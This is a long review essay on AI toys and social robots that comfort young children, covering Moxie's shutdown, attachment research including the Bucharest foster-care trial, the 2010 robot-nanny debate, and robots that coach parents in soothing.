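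A label could be useful if it were based on the right tests. Other groups have mostly looked for dangerous content. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer organisation, reported that a talking teddy bear called Kumma had told testers where to find matches and discussed sex. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, advised in January 2026 against AI toys for children aged five and under. Such testing is necessary, but a toy could pass and still tell a sad child to keep the fun going. Testers could also play the toy recordings of upset three-year-olds with a parent talking in the background, and check whether it picks up the child's voice, says when it is unsure and suggests finding an adult.

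In January 2026, California State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867, a bill that proposed a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots, to give regulators time to write safety rules. A ban would prevent harm from badly made toys, but researchers would need an exemption to study them. Otherwise, no one would know any more about the toys when the ban ended.

China regulates human-like AI more broadly, under rules that took effect in July 2026. Its regulators' December 2025 draft required services to tell users they were dealing with AI and to get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship. Being told that a toy is AI probably means very little to a three-year-old. The consent requirement at least involves a parent, but it doesn't make the toy better at recognizing when a child says "I'm sad".

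The Cambridge researchers suggest that parents keep such toys in rooms the family shares, join in the play, and talk with the child about what the toy says and how the child feels about it. A parent in the room can correct the toy when it answers the wrong person, and can go back to asking why the child is sad.

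## Moxie's shutdown and what a lasting relationship provides

The children in the Cambridge study were meeting Gabbo for the first time, so the study couldn't show what a talking toy might become to a child who kept it for years. The American company Embodied launched a talking robot called Moxie in 2020, and some children could have known it for four years by late 2024, when Embodied ran out of money.

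Moxie was about a foot tall, with a blue body, large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a product for teaching social and emotional skills through play, including taking turns, empathy and emotion regulation. Moxie cost $800 and offered weekly themes such as friendship, and activities such as meditation and drawing, according to *Sorry, kid, your robot friend is about to die* (Jacobs, 2024). The language models that wrote its speech and the filter that checked conversations for unsuitable topics ran on remote servers, not on the robot in the family's home.

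It is harder to establish how much Moxie remembered about a child. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a farewell that one owner filmed. Moxie used her name and thanked her for their chats, but it asked her to share a special memory instead of recalling one itself. A program that had stored only her name could have said the same things.

### What happened when the company closed

In early December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. Its *Closing FAQs* said that Moxie would probably stop working within days and would not work at all without the company's servers. Embodied offered no refunds, but said it would try to repay people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days if it sold the company or its assets.

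Embodied also gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children, written as if from the "Global Robotics Lab" in the robot's backstory. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed the company's public messages and owners' reactions online. They concluded that Embodied had no structured way of ending the relationship, so parents had to handle both the technical problems and their children's feelings.

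The servers lasted longer than Embodied had predicted. The company had told owners that nobody could replicate its services locally, but in January 2025 it released OpenMoxie, software that let families run the robot from a computer at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned that the servers would shut down by 30 January, and that any robot without an update and a working copy of OpenMoxie would then stop working. Embodied provided no customer support and referred owners to an online forum. It did not say whether a robot restarted with OpenMoxie would remember earlier conversations.

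A Moxie therefore works in 2026 only if someone in the family managed to install OpenMoxie and has kept it running. There appears to be no public count of how many still work. When Embodied released OpenMoxie, it was still looking for a permanent home for the robot but had no news to share.

There is much less evidence about children's grief than about the shutdown. In August 2025, Yang and colleagues searched three social media platforms and found only 11 separate videos directly about it. They made four clips of distressed children into a short film and showed it to 72 American adults. The participants most often held the company responsible, and were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue. The study recorded adults' opinions about the four clips and did not measure children's grief.

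Some children were clearly distressed, since the videos show them sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend. But parents have little reason to film a child who isn't upset, so the videos don't show how common this distress was. Yang and colleagues go too far in claiming that such losses are "profoundly more severe" for children than for adults, because they did not measure how upset any child was or for how long.

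Researchers know a little more about adults who lose chatbots. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed online communities of people whose AI companions had changed or closed. People who thought the change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. If children react similarly, telling a child that Moxie might come back could make the loss harder to accept.

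### Why it helps to know who will come

Attachment theory explains why it might matter whether the same person keeps comforting a child. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that babies evolved to stay close to particular adults because those adults protect them. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* puts the usual age for forming such attachments at seven to nine months.

The psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who worked with Bowlby, described how children use an attachment figure as a secure base. For example, a toddler at a playground leaves her father to play on the slide, glancing back now and then. She explores because she can return to him. When she falls and runs back crying, he becomes what attachment researchers call a safe haven. He holds her for a minute, and she goes back to the slide.

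Ainsworth's laboratory test, the Strange Situation, compresses this into about 20 minutes. A parent twice leaves a child aged about one in an unfamiliar room, and observers watch what the child does when the parent returns. A securely attached child seeks comfort if they need it, then resumes playing. An avoidant child ignores the parent or turns away, and an ambivalent child wants contact but resists it and stays upset. Researchers later added a disorganised category for children whose behaviour follows no consistent strategy.

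Bowlby thought that children build expectations, which he called internal working models, from hundreds of ordinary episodes. A child who has fallen, cried and been picked up many times comes to expect help. That expectation could itself calm the child, because they can begin to settle when they hear footsteps and can try something frightening before anyone has helped.

A child could learn some of this from a series of different adults. If ten carers each answered nine cries out of ten, the child might reasonably conclude that adults usually come. But the child wouldn't learn how any one carer gives comfort, and none of them would learn that this child likes to be left alone for a minute before a hug. An adult who stays can also repair a mistake later, for instance by apologising at bedtime for shouting at breakfast.

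### The Bucharest trial

The best experimental evidence on what happens without a lasting relationship comes from Romania, where many abandoned children lived in institutions. Carers worked in shifts, and each looked after many children. In *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*, Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues (2005) found serious attachment disturbances among institutionalized children aged 12 to 31 months. About 13% showed so little attachment behaviour, even towards their favourite carer, that the researchers couldn't classify their attachment.

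The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) describes how researchers drew slips from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to care as usual, which at first generally meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had hardly any foster care, so the researchers helped create a network of 56 families. Social workers supported the foster parents, and the researchers did not keep any child in an institution for the sake of the study.

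Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues (2010) assessed the children at three and a half and compared them with local children who had never lived in an institution, in *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children*. The table gives the percentage of each group in each category, as listed in the review *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*.

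| Attachment | Care as usual | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 17.5 | 49.2 | 64.7 |
| Avoidant | 24.6 | 19.7 | 11.8 |
| Ambivalent | 12.3 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Disorganised | 5.3 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Other insecure | 40.4 | 9.8 | 0 |

Foster care nearly tripled the proportion of children with a secure attachment. The benefit was much clearer in girls (63% compared with 12%) than in boys (35% compared with 21%, not a significant difference). Children who moved before age two were more likely to become securely attached than those who moved later. But the age at which children moved was not set by lottery, so the evidence about timing is weaker than the evidence for foster care itself.

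In *Causal effects of the early caregiving environment*, McLaughlin, Sheridan and colleagues (2015) gave the children, then about 13, a speech and arithmetic test like the one the girls took before phoning their mothers. The researchers tested 48 children from the foster care group, 43 from the care-as-usual group and 47 who had never lived in an institution.

The care-as-usual group reacted less than the foster care group. Their heart rate and blood pressure rose less during parts of the test, and their cortisol response was weaker (p = .016). The foster care group's responses were closer to those of children raised in their own families, though still somewhat weaker. Many of the heart and blood pressure differences were only just significant. Because the researchers tested several measures at several stages, the individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern.

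These results suggest that a test of a soothing device could mistake a weak stress response for calm. The children who had spent longest in institutions would have looked the calmest if judged only by how little their bodies reacted. McLaughlin and colleagues think it more likely that early neglect kept these children's stress systems highly active for so long that the systems later became less responsive. A healthy child's heart should speed up before a frightening speech and slow down afterwards.

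Other results come closer to showing how children handle later difficulties. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that among children who had prolonged institutional care, those who experienced more stressful events before adolescence had more behaviour problems, such as aggression, during adolescence. Children in the foster care group did not show this pattern. The 2023 analysis combined almost 20 years of assessments and found that foster care reduced psychological symptoms by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That may understate the benefit of family care, because all but 13 children in the care-as-usual group had also moved to families by age 18.

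The trial has some evidence on continuity itself. Thirty-seven of 65 children in the foster care group no longer lived with their original foster family by age 16 to 18. Healio (2023) reports that those who had stayed did better mentally and physically, particularly in adolescence. The two groups had similar IQ, growth and symptoms as infants, so early differences are less likely to explain this. But no one randomised which placements lasted, and a teenager's behaviour problems may cause a placement to end as well as result from its ending.

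None of this shows what a robot would do. Foster care gave the children a lasting caregiver, but also more touch, conversation and individual attention. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an analysis in which the quality of care statistically accounted for foster care's effect on everyday skills. Better care may therefore explain much of what looks like a benefit of continuity. Children with a Moxie also generally had a family, so their situation was very different from that of children in the institutions. Whether a robot that did most of the caring would damage attachment is a separate dispute.

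The trial does show that young children need more than food, shelter and a rota of busy adults. The review suggests that children in institutions may become disorganised because constant staff changes give them little chance to form an organised attachment. In one small American institution with low staff turnover, 47% of the children were securely attached. That study had only 16 children, but it suggests that paid carers can become attachment figures if enough of them stay.

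### Children who keep a robot for years

Nobody appears to have tested whether a robot can become an attachment figure in Bowlby's sense. The best evidence about long-term use of a robot comes from Luka, a small robot with expressive eyes that reads picture books aloud. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) reports interviews with 19 families around Toronto who had taken part in a study of Luka four years earlier, when their children were aged three to six. Eighteen still had the robot.

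Most families had become fond of the robot. Eight children called it a friend or part of the family. One nine-year-old cried "He's dead! We killed him!" when the battery ran out, and recovered once the robot restarted. An eight-year-old who was anxious about the dark took it to her room because it made her feel that someone was there.

But families used the robot much less after the first year, and only a few described using it for comfort. Many kept it as a reminder of early childhood, gave it to a younger sibling or played music on it. One family gave it to a cousin, and the daughter, who had stopped using it, didn't object.

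Zhao and McEwen suggest that children in ten of the families had formed an attachment to Luka as a "transitional object or attachment figure". A transitional object, such as Winnicott's blanket, is very different from an attachment figure, and a robot that a child likes to see on a shelf is more like the blanket. The interviews also relied on memory, and the account is careless in places. For example, it describes the family that gave Luka away as displaying it under a handmade name plaque.

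Cagiltay, White and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement*, placed a reading robot in 14 homes for four weeks. Holidays, visits, parents' involvement and the children's own interests affected how much the children used it, so a child can use a robot less for a while and still be fond of it.

### What an AI can and can't keep up

A machine could provide some parts of a lasting relationship quite well. As of 2026, it can recognise a child by face, voice or account, though it may mix up siblings. It can also keep a record of past upsets. A typical system saves notes about earlier conversations, searches them when the child speaks, and gives the relevant ones to the language model before it replies. A note might say that the child cried after her grandmother left, wanted to be alone for a bit, and then asked for a story.

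With that note, the robot could respond better next time than a kind stranger would. But it has to choose the right note, and remembering earlier interactions was one of the weaker skills of DinoCompanion, the dinosaur robot. Unlike a childminder's memories of a child, the notes can also become the property of a new owner. Embodied told its customers that it would delete their data when it dissolved, unless someone bought the company, in which case the buyer would get the data.

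A stable character is harder to guarantee, because a company can replace the language model and keep every note. The child would then have a companion that knows about her grandmother but jokes differently, or won't discuss things it used to. Parents change too, but rarely this suddenly. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes adults who felt they had lost a particular partner after an update like this.

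Running the model at home would avoid forced updates. *Rethinking local-first AI assistants* (Shen, 2026), written for the chip designer Arm, says that running a model on one's own hardware is no longer unusual, but that fitting it into everyday life, including retaining saved information, is harder. A voice that suits a four-year-old may also annoy a nine-year-old, so families would need a way to choose when to update the model.

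Availability is a machine's greatest strength in the short term. It can answer as patiently at three in the morning as at noon, which no parent can do every night. Over years, that availability depends on the servers running, someone paying any subscription, and the company surviving. Embodied's terms allowed the company to end the service at any time without notice. Luka was more dependable in this respect because its basic functions kept working offline after updates stopped.

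A talking robot mostly can't share a child's life outside their conversations. A father who was at the funeral, or who also misses the dog, can understand why his son is quiet without being told. They also do things together that aren't about feelings, such as cooking or waiting for a bus, and much of the comfort comes during these activities. Even if a robot recorded all of this, it wouldn't have lived through the events as the father did.

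The remaining thing a lasting relationship provides is commitment that continues when keeping it requires sacrifice. A mother who gets up for the fourth time in a night gives up sleep, but a robot gives up nothing. Its maker pays to keep it running and may stop. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* blames Moxie's end on the cost of its language model, while Embodied, the robot's maker, blamed the loss of an investor. Either way, the company could not afford to keep the service going.

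A baby probably doesn't know what its mother has given up and only needs her to come. A company could make a robot more dependable by setting money aside for its servers or building it to work offline. But older children notice what a parent gives up for them. A ten-year-old whose father leaves work early to see her after a bad day learns that she matters to him, which a robot that is always available can't show her.

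### Children lose people too

The possibility of loss is a poor reason by itself to keep a comforting robot away from a child. Children also lose grandparents and pets, and most change teachers every year. We still expect a teacher to comfort a crying five-year-old who will have a different teacher in September.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* overstates how different losing a machine is from losing a person. It argues that the loss is abrupt, affects every user at once, and comes with no illness beforehand and no chance of reunion. But a fatal accident gives no warning either, while Moxie's owners had several weeks' notice and some of them could restart the robot. The paper is more convincing when it argues that people don't take such grief seriously. Relatives who would grieve with a child for a grandmother may find it funny that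 the child is grieving for a robot.

A machine may also be more available than some adults. For a child whose parents are ill or work nights, a robot that listens every evening could be a real improvement. But this child would lose the most if the company closed. Attentive parents can help a child through the sadness of losing a friend, but a child who relied mainly on the robot would have lost the usual source of that help too.

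Companies could make the ending easier by planning for it before they sell the product. *"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends that platforms provide closure and direct users towards other people. Zhao and McEwen suggest that a robot could propose moving on to help another child, as happened with the Luka that went to a cousin. For a robot like Moxie, this would require software that still worked after the company closed.

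## The dispute over robot nannies

Children who owned a Moxie still had adults to look after them. In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Noel and Amanda Sharkey considered what would happen to a young child if a robot provided most of the care.

Companies in Japan and South Korea were then developing robots to watch and entertain small children. One, PaPeRo, sent pictures of the child to a parent's phone, and told jokes or danced when it got stuck in a conversation. A website advertised a much simpler Hello Kitty robot as perfect for people without much time to spend with their child. One online reviewer claimed to have found her 18-month-old asleep at one in the morning, curled around the robot. The Sharkeys couldn't verify the reviews, and some read like jokes.

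In 2010, the journal *Interaction Studies* published the Sharkeys' article on robot nannies with 18 commentaries and a response. Most of the dispute is about attachment, but it is directly relevant to co-regulation in the functional sense, because the Sharkeys doubted that a robot could respond to distress in a way that helps a child develop.

### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Young children readily bond with robots and believe that robots have thoughts and feelings.
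2. To become securely attached, a child needs a sensitive carer, who notices the child's signals and responds promptly and appropriately.
3. To respond appropriately, a carer has to grasp why the child is upset, as well as recognising the expression on the child's face.
4. A robot that responds to what the child does, but often inappropriately, would at best produce an insecure attachment.
5. If a robot provided nearly all of a child's care, the result could be worse, and might include an attachment disorder.

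The Sharkeys conclude that nobody should use a robot as a child's main carer or as a substitute for a nanny.

The claim about causes is important because a child may cry in much the same way over a lost toy or because someone has abused her, but she needs very different help. Another child may howl over something trivial because his parents had a row the night before. Adults also guess wrong, but they can use the child's reaction to guess again, as in Tronick's account of repair.

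The Sharkeys cite Mary Ainsworth's work to show what inappropriate responses might do. It describes mothers who tried to play with a tired baby or feed one who wanted company. Such mothers respond, but to the wrong need, and their babies are more likely to be insecurely attached. Gabbo's cheerful answer to "I'm sad" was a mistake of this kind.

The Sharkeys base their worst case on the Romanian institutions and Harlow's monkeys. A later experiment found that monkeys developed more normally if their cloth mother swung from the ceiling than if it stood still. Monkeys raised with dogs did even better. The Sharkeys therefore accept that a robot might be better than nothing in a terrible orphanage, but they worry that governments would use this as an excuse not to hire staff.

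### Toddlers and the robot QRIO

Striking evidence that small children bond with robots comes from a nursery in San Diego. *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007) describes 45 sessions, averaging 50 minutes, in which toddlers aged 18 to 24 months could play with QRIO, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall. The children could go to another room if they wanted. A teacher was always present, and a researcher sent the robot a brief instruction about every two minutes.

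At first QRIO didn't seem to respond to the children. From the eleventh session it giggled whenever a child touched its head, and the children began to approach it much more. By the end they touched it mostly on the hands and arms, as they did with each other. They were rough with a motionless toy robot that looked like QRIO, but never with QRIO. They ignored a teddy bear that had been popular with children of this age. When QRIO lay down with a low battery, some of them put a blanket over it and said "night-night".

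The researchers then made QRIO predictable. In six sessions, it danced to the same song 20 times in a row. Observers watching the videos rated the quality of the interaction much lower, and the ratings recovered only when the researchers restored the robot's full range of behaviour.

Tanaka and colleagues conclude that "long-term bonding and socialization occurred". The study shows that toddlers can treat a robot as more than a toy for several months, but not that they became attached to it in Bowlby's sense. The children looked after the robot, QRIO, and the researchers did not report whether a crying toddler went to it or to the teacher. About a dozen children shared the robot for less than 40 hours in total.

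The Sharkeys acknowledge that roboticists use words such as "bonding" more loosely than developmental psychologists do. This leaves a gap in their argument, because a child who is fond of a robot may have no attachment to it, secure or insecure.

### Why the critics were less worried

In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* (2010), Joanna Bryson, then a computer scientist at the University of Bath, argues that the Sharkeys describe such an extreme danger that parents may ignore their sensible warnings. She expected manufacturers to play down what their robots could do, because no company wants to be liable for harming a child. They would sell toys and monitoring devices with disclaimers on the box. Parents would discover that the robots kept children busy and use them much as they use television. An adult would still need to be close enough to handle emergencies,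 so robots would mostly add to human care. The adult might then get more done, or look after more children without becoming exhausted.

Bryson herself had a serious worry that some children might come to prefer robots, because they respond more reliably than people, and bond less closely with parents and friends. She suggested studying people who would rather play online games against a computer than against a person. But she also thought that a reliable companion might comfort some children and strengthen their sense of self-worth, so a preference for machines would not by itself prove harm.

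In *Strange Carers* (2010), Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt distinguish bonding from attachment. By their criteria, an attachment figure gives a child comfort and a base for exploring, but the child must also know the figure well, see them as someone others can't simply replace, and grieve if they are lost. A part-time robot might become familiar and offer a little comfort, but they thought it unlikely to meet all these criteria.

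They compare a parent and a robot to a doctor, who is responsible for the overall plan, and a nurse, who handles much of the daily work and knows when to call the doctor back. On this view, a child with a part-time robot would still be attached to the parent, and the child's development would depend mainly on the quality of the parent's care, so a robot's poor responses would do limited damage. But a parent who used the robot to avoid the child could do harm, because the child might sense that the parent was unavailable.

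Petters and his colleagues did not think a robot could be a child's only carer. Besides comforting a child, a good attachment figure explains things, removes obstacles, and helps the child decide whether a bad experience was typical or a fluke. These tasks get harder for a machine as the child grows. They added that even a human parent would probably fail without other people to learn from.

Belpaeme and Morse (2010), in *Time will tell why it is too early to worry*, thought the speculation was premature. They argued that families already hand over much of their childcare to schools and other people, and that technology already replaces some direct contact. They also objected to the comparison with Harlow's monkeys, since a robot can interact with a child in ways a wire figure can't.

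David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić work on socially assistive robots, which help people through social interaction. As *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) summarises their objection, they doubted that such robots would fool anyone for long enough to create a market for robot nannies, because children aged 5 to 15 in their studies quickly realised that a robot was less socially capable than a person. If Feil-Seifer and Matarić are right, robots can realistically do only limited jobs that add to what adults do.

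### The Sharkeys' response

The Sharkeys replied that they did not object to research on robots for therapy or teaching, but worried about what companies might do with it. They were also thinking of younger children than the ones Feil-Seifer and Matarić had studied. They pointed out that a child can become fond of a robot that seems less clever than a person. Children's fondness for blankets supports this.

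The Sharkeys deliberately chose the extreme case, much as engineers sometimes load a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. This is a reasonable way to find possible dangers, but it can't show how much robot care it takes to cause harm, and smaller amounts may be safe.

The commentaries did change their minds about how robot nannies would arrive. They accepted that a robot might start by helping with recipes and entertaining the children, then take over more of the care as parents came to trust it. They called this "mission creep". Long working hours could push even well-meaning parents to leave more of the care to the robot.

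They also worried that the law would not stop it. In one British case, a court jailed two parents who had left their 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions, although the child was not physically harmed. A robot that kept the child safe and could call the parents home would make such a case harder to prosecute. Emotional harm is hard to prove because a child's problems may have many other causes.

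### Is it wrong to let a child think a robot cares?

The Sharkeys think an illusion becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads parents to believe that a robot can meet a child's emotional needs. They compare a trick picture on paper, which is entertaining, with one painted on a road that makes drivers crash. A puppet show, like the picture on paper, is harmless.

Belpaeme and Morse reply that adults create false beliefs in children all the time. Parents do this with the tooth fairy, but they choose that story and can end it when they like, and children don't depend on the tooth fairy for comfort. A company chooses what a talking toy says about its feelings, and may make more money if the child believes it.

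It is hard to tell how far children are deceived. The Sharkeys describe a study in which about two thirds of preschoolers credited AIBO, a robotic dog, with mental states. The children said much the same about a stuffed dog, but they mistreated it 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. In another study, when a robot called Kismet failed to speak to children aged 5 to 13, they decided that it was deaf, ill, shy or asleep. Showing them the machinery did little to change their view of Kismet. Some of this was probably pretending, and small children may not draw the line between pretending and believing where adults do.

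Deceiving parents may do more harm than deceiving children. In *Child-centered home service design for a family robot companion*, parents who had tried a robot at home found it remarkable that it understood their child's deep feelings, but the study did not test what the robot understood. A child who thinks a toy loves her can still run to her father when she falls over, but he may be slower to come if he believes the toy understands her.

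### What has changed since 2010

Later research supports a modest version of the claim about bonding. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review, found that children felt closer to more responsive robots and trusted them more. There is much less evidence about the youngest children. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* found 29 studies, most of which were controlled laboratory experiments, and only one observed children with a robot over a long period.

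The claim that children need sensitive care has held up well, and the trials of foster care and parent coaching provide causal evidence for it. But the studies of ordinary play between mothers and babies found that sensitive care doesn't have to be constant or perfect.

The Sharkeys' discussion of language is now out of date. The robots they examined understood simple commands, up to about 1,000 in one case. The Sharkeys correctly expected conversation to become superficially convincing, but they thought it would be extremely difficult to write rules for adjusting speech to a child's understanding. Language models can make this adjustment without anyone writing such rules, and can explain a death differently to a four-year-old and a nine-year-old.

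Better language ability only partly solves the problem of working out why a child is upset. A language model can easily suggest a connection between a boy's screaming about a broken biscuit and his parents' argument last night, if someone tells it about both. The Sharkeys thought this kind of reasoning needed human common sense, which no longer seems right. They also suggested that people understand a child's pain because they have felt similar pain. Such experience may help, but a father who has never been afraid of dogs can still comfort a daughter who is.

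Knowing what has just happened in the room is harder for a machine, as Gabbo's mishearing showed, though better sensors should help. Knowing about the child's wider life is harder still, since a robot can know about last night's argument only if it was listening or someone told it. The Sharkeys had already asked who should see the recordings if a robot stored a child's whole life, whether the child could later destroy them, and what a robot should do if a child confided that a parent was hurting her.

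Nobody seems to have tested the Sharkeys' prediction of insecure attachment by assessing children's attachment to a robot that regularly looks after them. Insecure attachment is also not a disorder, and it was common even among the children in the Bucharest project who had never lived in an institution.

Some of the critics' predictions also look wrong. Torras (2010), in *Robbie, the pioneer robot nanny*, counted it as an advantage that robot nannies "do not come and go like their human counterparts", but children lost Moxie when its maker ran out of money. Petters and colleagues thought children were unlikely to mourn a part-time robot, yet some children plainly grieved for Moxie. Bryson was right that companies would sell their products as toys and not as nannies, but she also expected them to undersell those products. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* describes teddy bears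 sold as children's "AI friends", with promises to comfort as well as entertain.

### A newer worry: robots that are too easy to get on with

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who gives deaf children cochlear implants, makes a similar case in her book *Human Raised*. She noticed that some of her patients learned to talk fairly easily after the operation while others struggled, and came to believe this was partly because of how much adults talked with them. Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), an article from NPR, reports her fear that AI will replace the exchanges young children learn from.

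The Sharkeys mainly feared that robots would respond too crudely, while Suskind also fears that they will be too pleasant. Like Tronick, she thinks children learn to manage emotions partly by repairing misunderstandings with their parents. An endlessly patient and approving machine might leave them less prepared for other people.

This resembles Bryson's worry about reliability, and no one has properly tested either. The QRIO toddlers lost interest when the robot became predictable, which is weak evidence against the idea that children prefer predictable partners. But a robot can be endlessly patient without repeating itself. Gabbo often frustrated children, so frustration alone can't be what helps. Suskind, in *AI Is the Ultra-Processed Food of Childhood*, rightly emphasises that the parent reconnects with the child afterwards.

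Suskind compares AI companions to an early infant formula that the German chemist Justus von Liebig devised in the 19th century. A French physician gave it to four newborns, and all died within days. In an interview for Chicago magazine's *How to Human-Raise Your Children*, she explains that nobody had yet discovered vitamins, so Liebig couldn't know what was missing. The comparison is a good argument for testing a substitute before selling it. But modern formula feeds millions of babies safely, so Liebig's failure is weak evidence that no substitute can ever work.

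Suskind supports some uses of AI around children. She welcomes tools that relieve parents of chores, and a study that found children were less anxious when they practised reading to robots. But she worries when machines start to replace human relationships. She also fears that a childhood with plenty of human attention will become a luxury, with cheap AI for everyone else. The Sharkeys had the same fear about underfunded orphanages.

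Few recent defences of AI companions for small children are as careful as Bryson's. The Hastings Center's bioethics essay *AI Toy Story* mentions relief for parents, personalised bedtime stories and possible help with learning, but sets these against safety and ethical concerns. A defender could now add that machines talk far better than they did in 2010, and that for some children the alternative is an evening alone with a television. This is a reasonable case for using machines to supplement human care, but not for handing over most of a child's care to them.

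### How much robot care is too much?

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they are mostly discussing different amounts of care. The Sharkeys concede that a couple of hours a day with a robot is probably no worse than watching television. According to their response, nearly all the commentators thought care by robots alone was a bad idea.

| Robot's role | Example | Views in 2010 | Evidence |
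|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement | Plays with the child while a parent cooks | Most thought it acceptable | Mostly short studies, with a few lasting months or years |
| Frequent substitute | Handles most bedtimes and after-school upsets | Disagreement about how much harm it would do, and to whom | Indirect, from day care and screens |
| Main carer | Looks after the child nearly all day | Almost everyone opposed it | Indirect, from institutions and monkeys |

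Some commentators objected even to using robots as a supplement. The Sharkeys report that Carsten Zoll and Caroline Spielhagen considered a robot worse than television, because it responds to the child and so invites a relationship. Zoll and Spielhagen also wanted evidence that robots benefit children, not just that they do no harm. Few ordinary toys would meet that standard, but it is sensible for a product marketed as comforting to children.

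Commentators also disagree about the age from which children would be safe with a robot nanny. One put it at 12 months, reasoning that children already have their main attachments by then, while another put it at five years. Neither limit is based on a direct test.

The most useful evidence about frequent substitute care comes from human day care. The Sharkeys cite a study of children aged three to five. Children with an attentive, responsive childminder had similar cortisol levels to children at home with their mothers, while children in groups with less individual attention showed signs of more stress. The effect of part-time care on a child therefore depends on its quality, and the same might be true of part-time care by a robot.

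For co-regulation, the number of times a robot replaces a person's comfort is probably a better measure than the hours it is used. Suppose two toddlers each get upset six times a day. One has a robot that plays with her for two hours but calls a parent whenever she cries. The other has a robot that soothes her for five minutes each time she cries, so it runs for only half an hour but replaces a person's comfort all six times. The second robot seems more likely to affect how a child learns to handle distress, although a daily time limit would be more likely to allow it.

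No researcher could ethically assign children to near-exclusive robot care, so the Sharkeys' worst case will probably remain untested. But researchers could compare a robot that only plays with one that also tries to comfort, for a limited time and with parents free to step in. They could record whom each child goes to when hurt, before the robot arrives and some months later.

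## Robots and AI tools that help the parent do the soothing

Most of the debate about robot nannies was about how much of a parent's job a robot could take over. Some designers instead try to make that job easier for the parent. Their machines lead parent and child through a breathing exercise, suggest a better question for the parent to ask, or warn the parent that a tantrum is coming.

Human coaches already help parents soothe their children, and the ABC coaching programme had measurable effects on children years later. There is therefore better evidence for helping the parent than for any device that soothes a child directly. But the evidence comes from coaching by trained people, and no one has yet shown that software can do the same.

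### A robot at the LEGO table

In *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots*, Li, Schijve and colleagues (2025) tested MiRo-E, a robot that looks like a small animal, with two families. One was a ten-year-old girl with ADHD and her mother, and the other was an autistic ten-year-old girl and her father.

Each pair had 15 minutes to build a LEGO set. Only the parent could see the instructions, and only the child could touch the bricks. They swapped roles for a second round. MiRo-E sat between them, usually with its eyes closed and its head drooping as if asleep.

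The researchers watched remotely. When they saw signs of trouble, they activated the robot and chose one of five interventions. In each, a language model composed the robot's words from a written instruction, and the robot made a movement the researchers had programmed.

When the parent and child argued, MiRo-E led them in deep breathing, moving its head up and down in time with a light on its back. When the child got stuck or made progress, the robot gave the parent an example of how to praise her. If either of them sounded discouraged, it acknowledged the parent's efforts and asked the child what she was feeling. It could also joke with a distracted child to bring her back to the game.

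The fifth intervention was for moments when the parent or child tried to physically control the other. The robot told the parent how gentle touch can comfort a child. It then acted sad and invited the child to cheer it up by stroking its back. When it sensed her hand, it blinked and slowly turned its head and ears. As with Purrble, the child soothed a robot, but this robot also reminded her parent to soothe her.

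Both parents said they felt supported when MiRo-E recognised their stress. "Finally, you notice me!" the father told it. The mother and both girls later took deep breaths without prompting. The mother also asked her daughter how stressed she was and suggested a break, and the father said he had started to praise his daughter more. When the girl with ADHD was close to a meltdown, the robot drew her attention away from the game.

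Breathing, praise and breaks are useful because a family can keep using them without the robot. But the study had only two pairs, no comparison group and no measure of how well anyone regulated their emotions. The game's timer also stopped whenever someone talked to MiRo-E, so a robot that only called time-outs might have relaxed them nearly as much.

The robot replied slowly, sometimes talked over people and could not tell who was speaking. Once, when it addressed the father about praise, his daughter answered first, and it continued as if he had answered. The robot distracted her even while it was simulating sleep, and her father had to steer her back to the bricks.

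Both girls also turned to the robot for comfort. The autistic girl tried to wake it because she was stressed and wanted to talk, although her father was sitting across the table. When MiRo-E said it was stressed too, she apologised to it for having to finish the game. A child who is already stressed may not need to look after a robot as well.

### A robot that leads the session

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested a newer version with six parent-child pairs, with children aged 6 to 12. This robot led a planned session instead of waiting for trouble. It asked parent and child to take turns describing a recent bad feeling. It then explained some ways of handling such feelings, guided the pair through one, such as deep breathing or soothing touch, and asked when they might use that method in daily life. It was instructed to use jokes and simple words with the child, and to respond gently to the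 parent's difficulties.

The language model, GPT-4o, now chose the robot's movements as well as its words, by producing a code for one of six behaviours: happy, sad, celebrating, curious, listening or asleep. For "sad", the robot lowered its gaze, backed away and sighed. Its sensors could also trigger a movement directly, so it reacted at once when someone stroked it. A human operator could pause the robot, block a reply or move the session on, but never had to intervene because of an unsuitable reply.

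Parents liked the robot's suggestions, such as those about the stress of moving to a new school. But in some sessions the child and the robot talked while the parent watched. The software used context to infer who was speaking, and it merged people's words when two of them spoke at once. Better speech software could fix the merging, but an animal-like robot that tells jokes will probably still draw a child's attention away from the parent.

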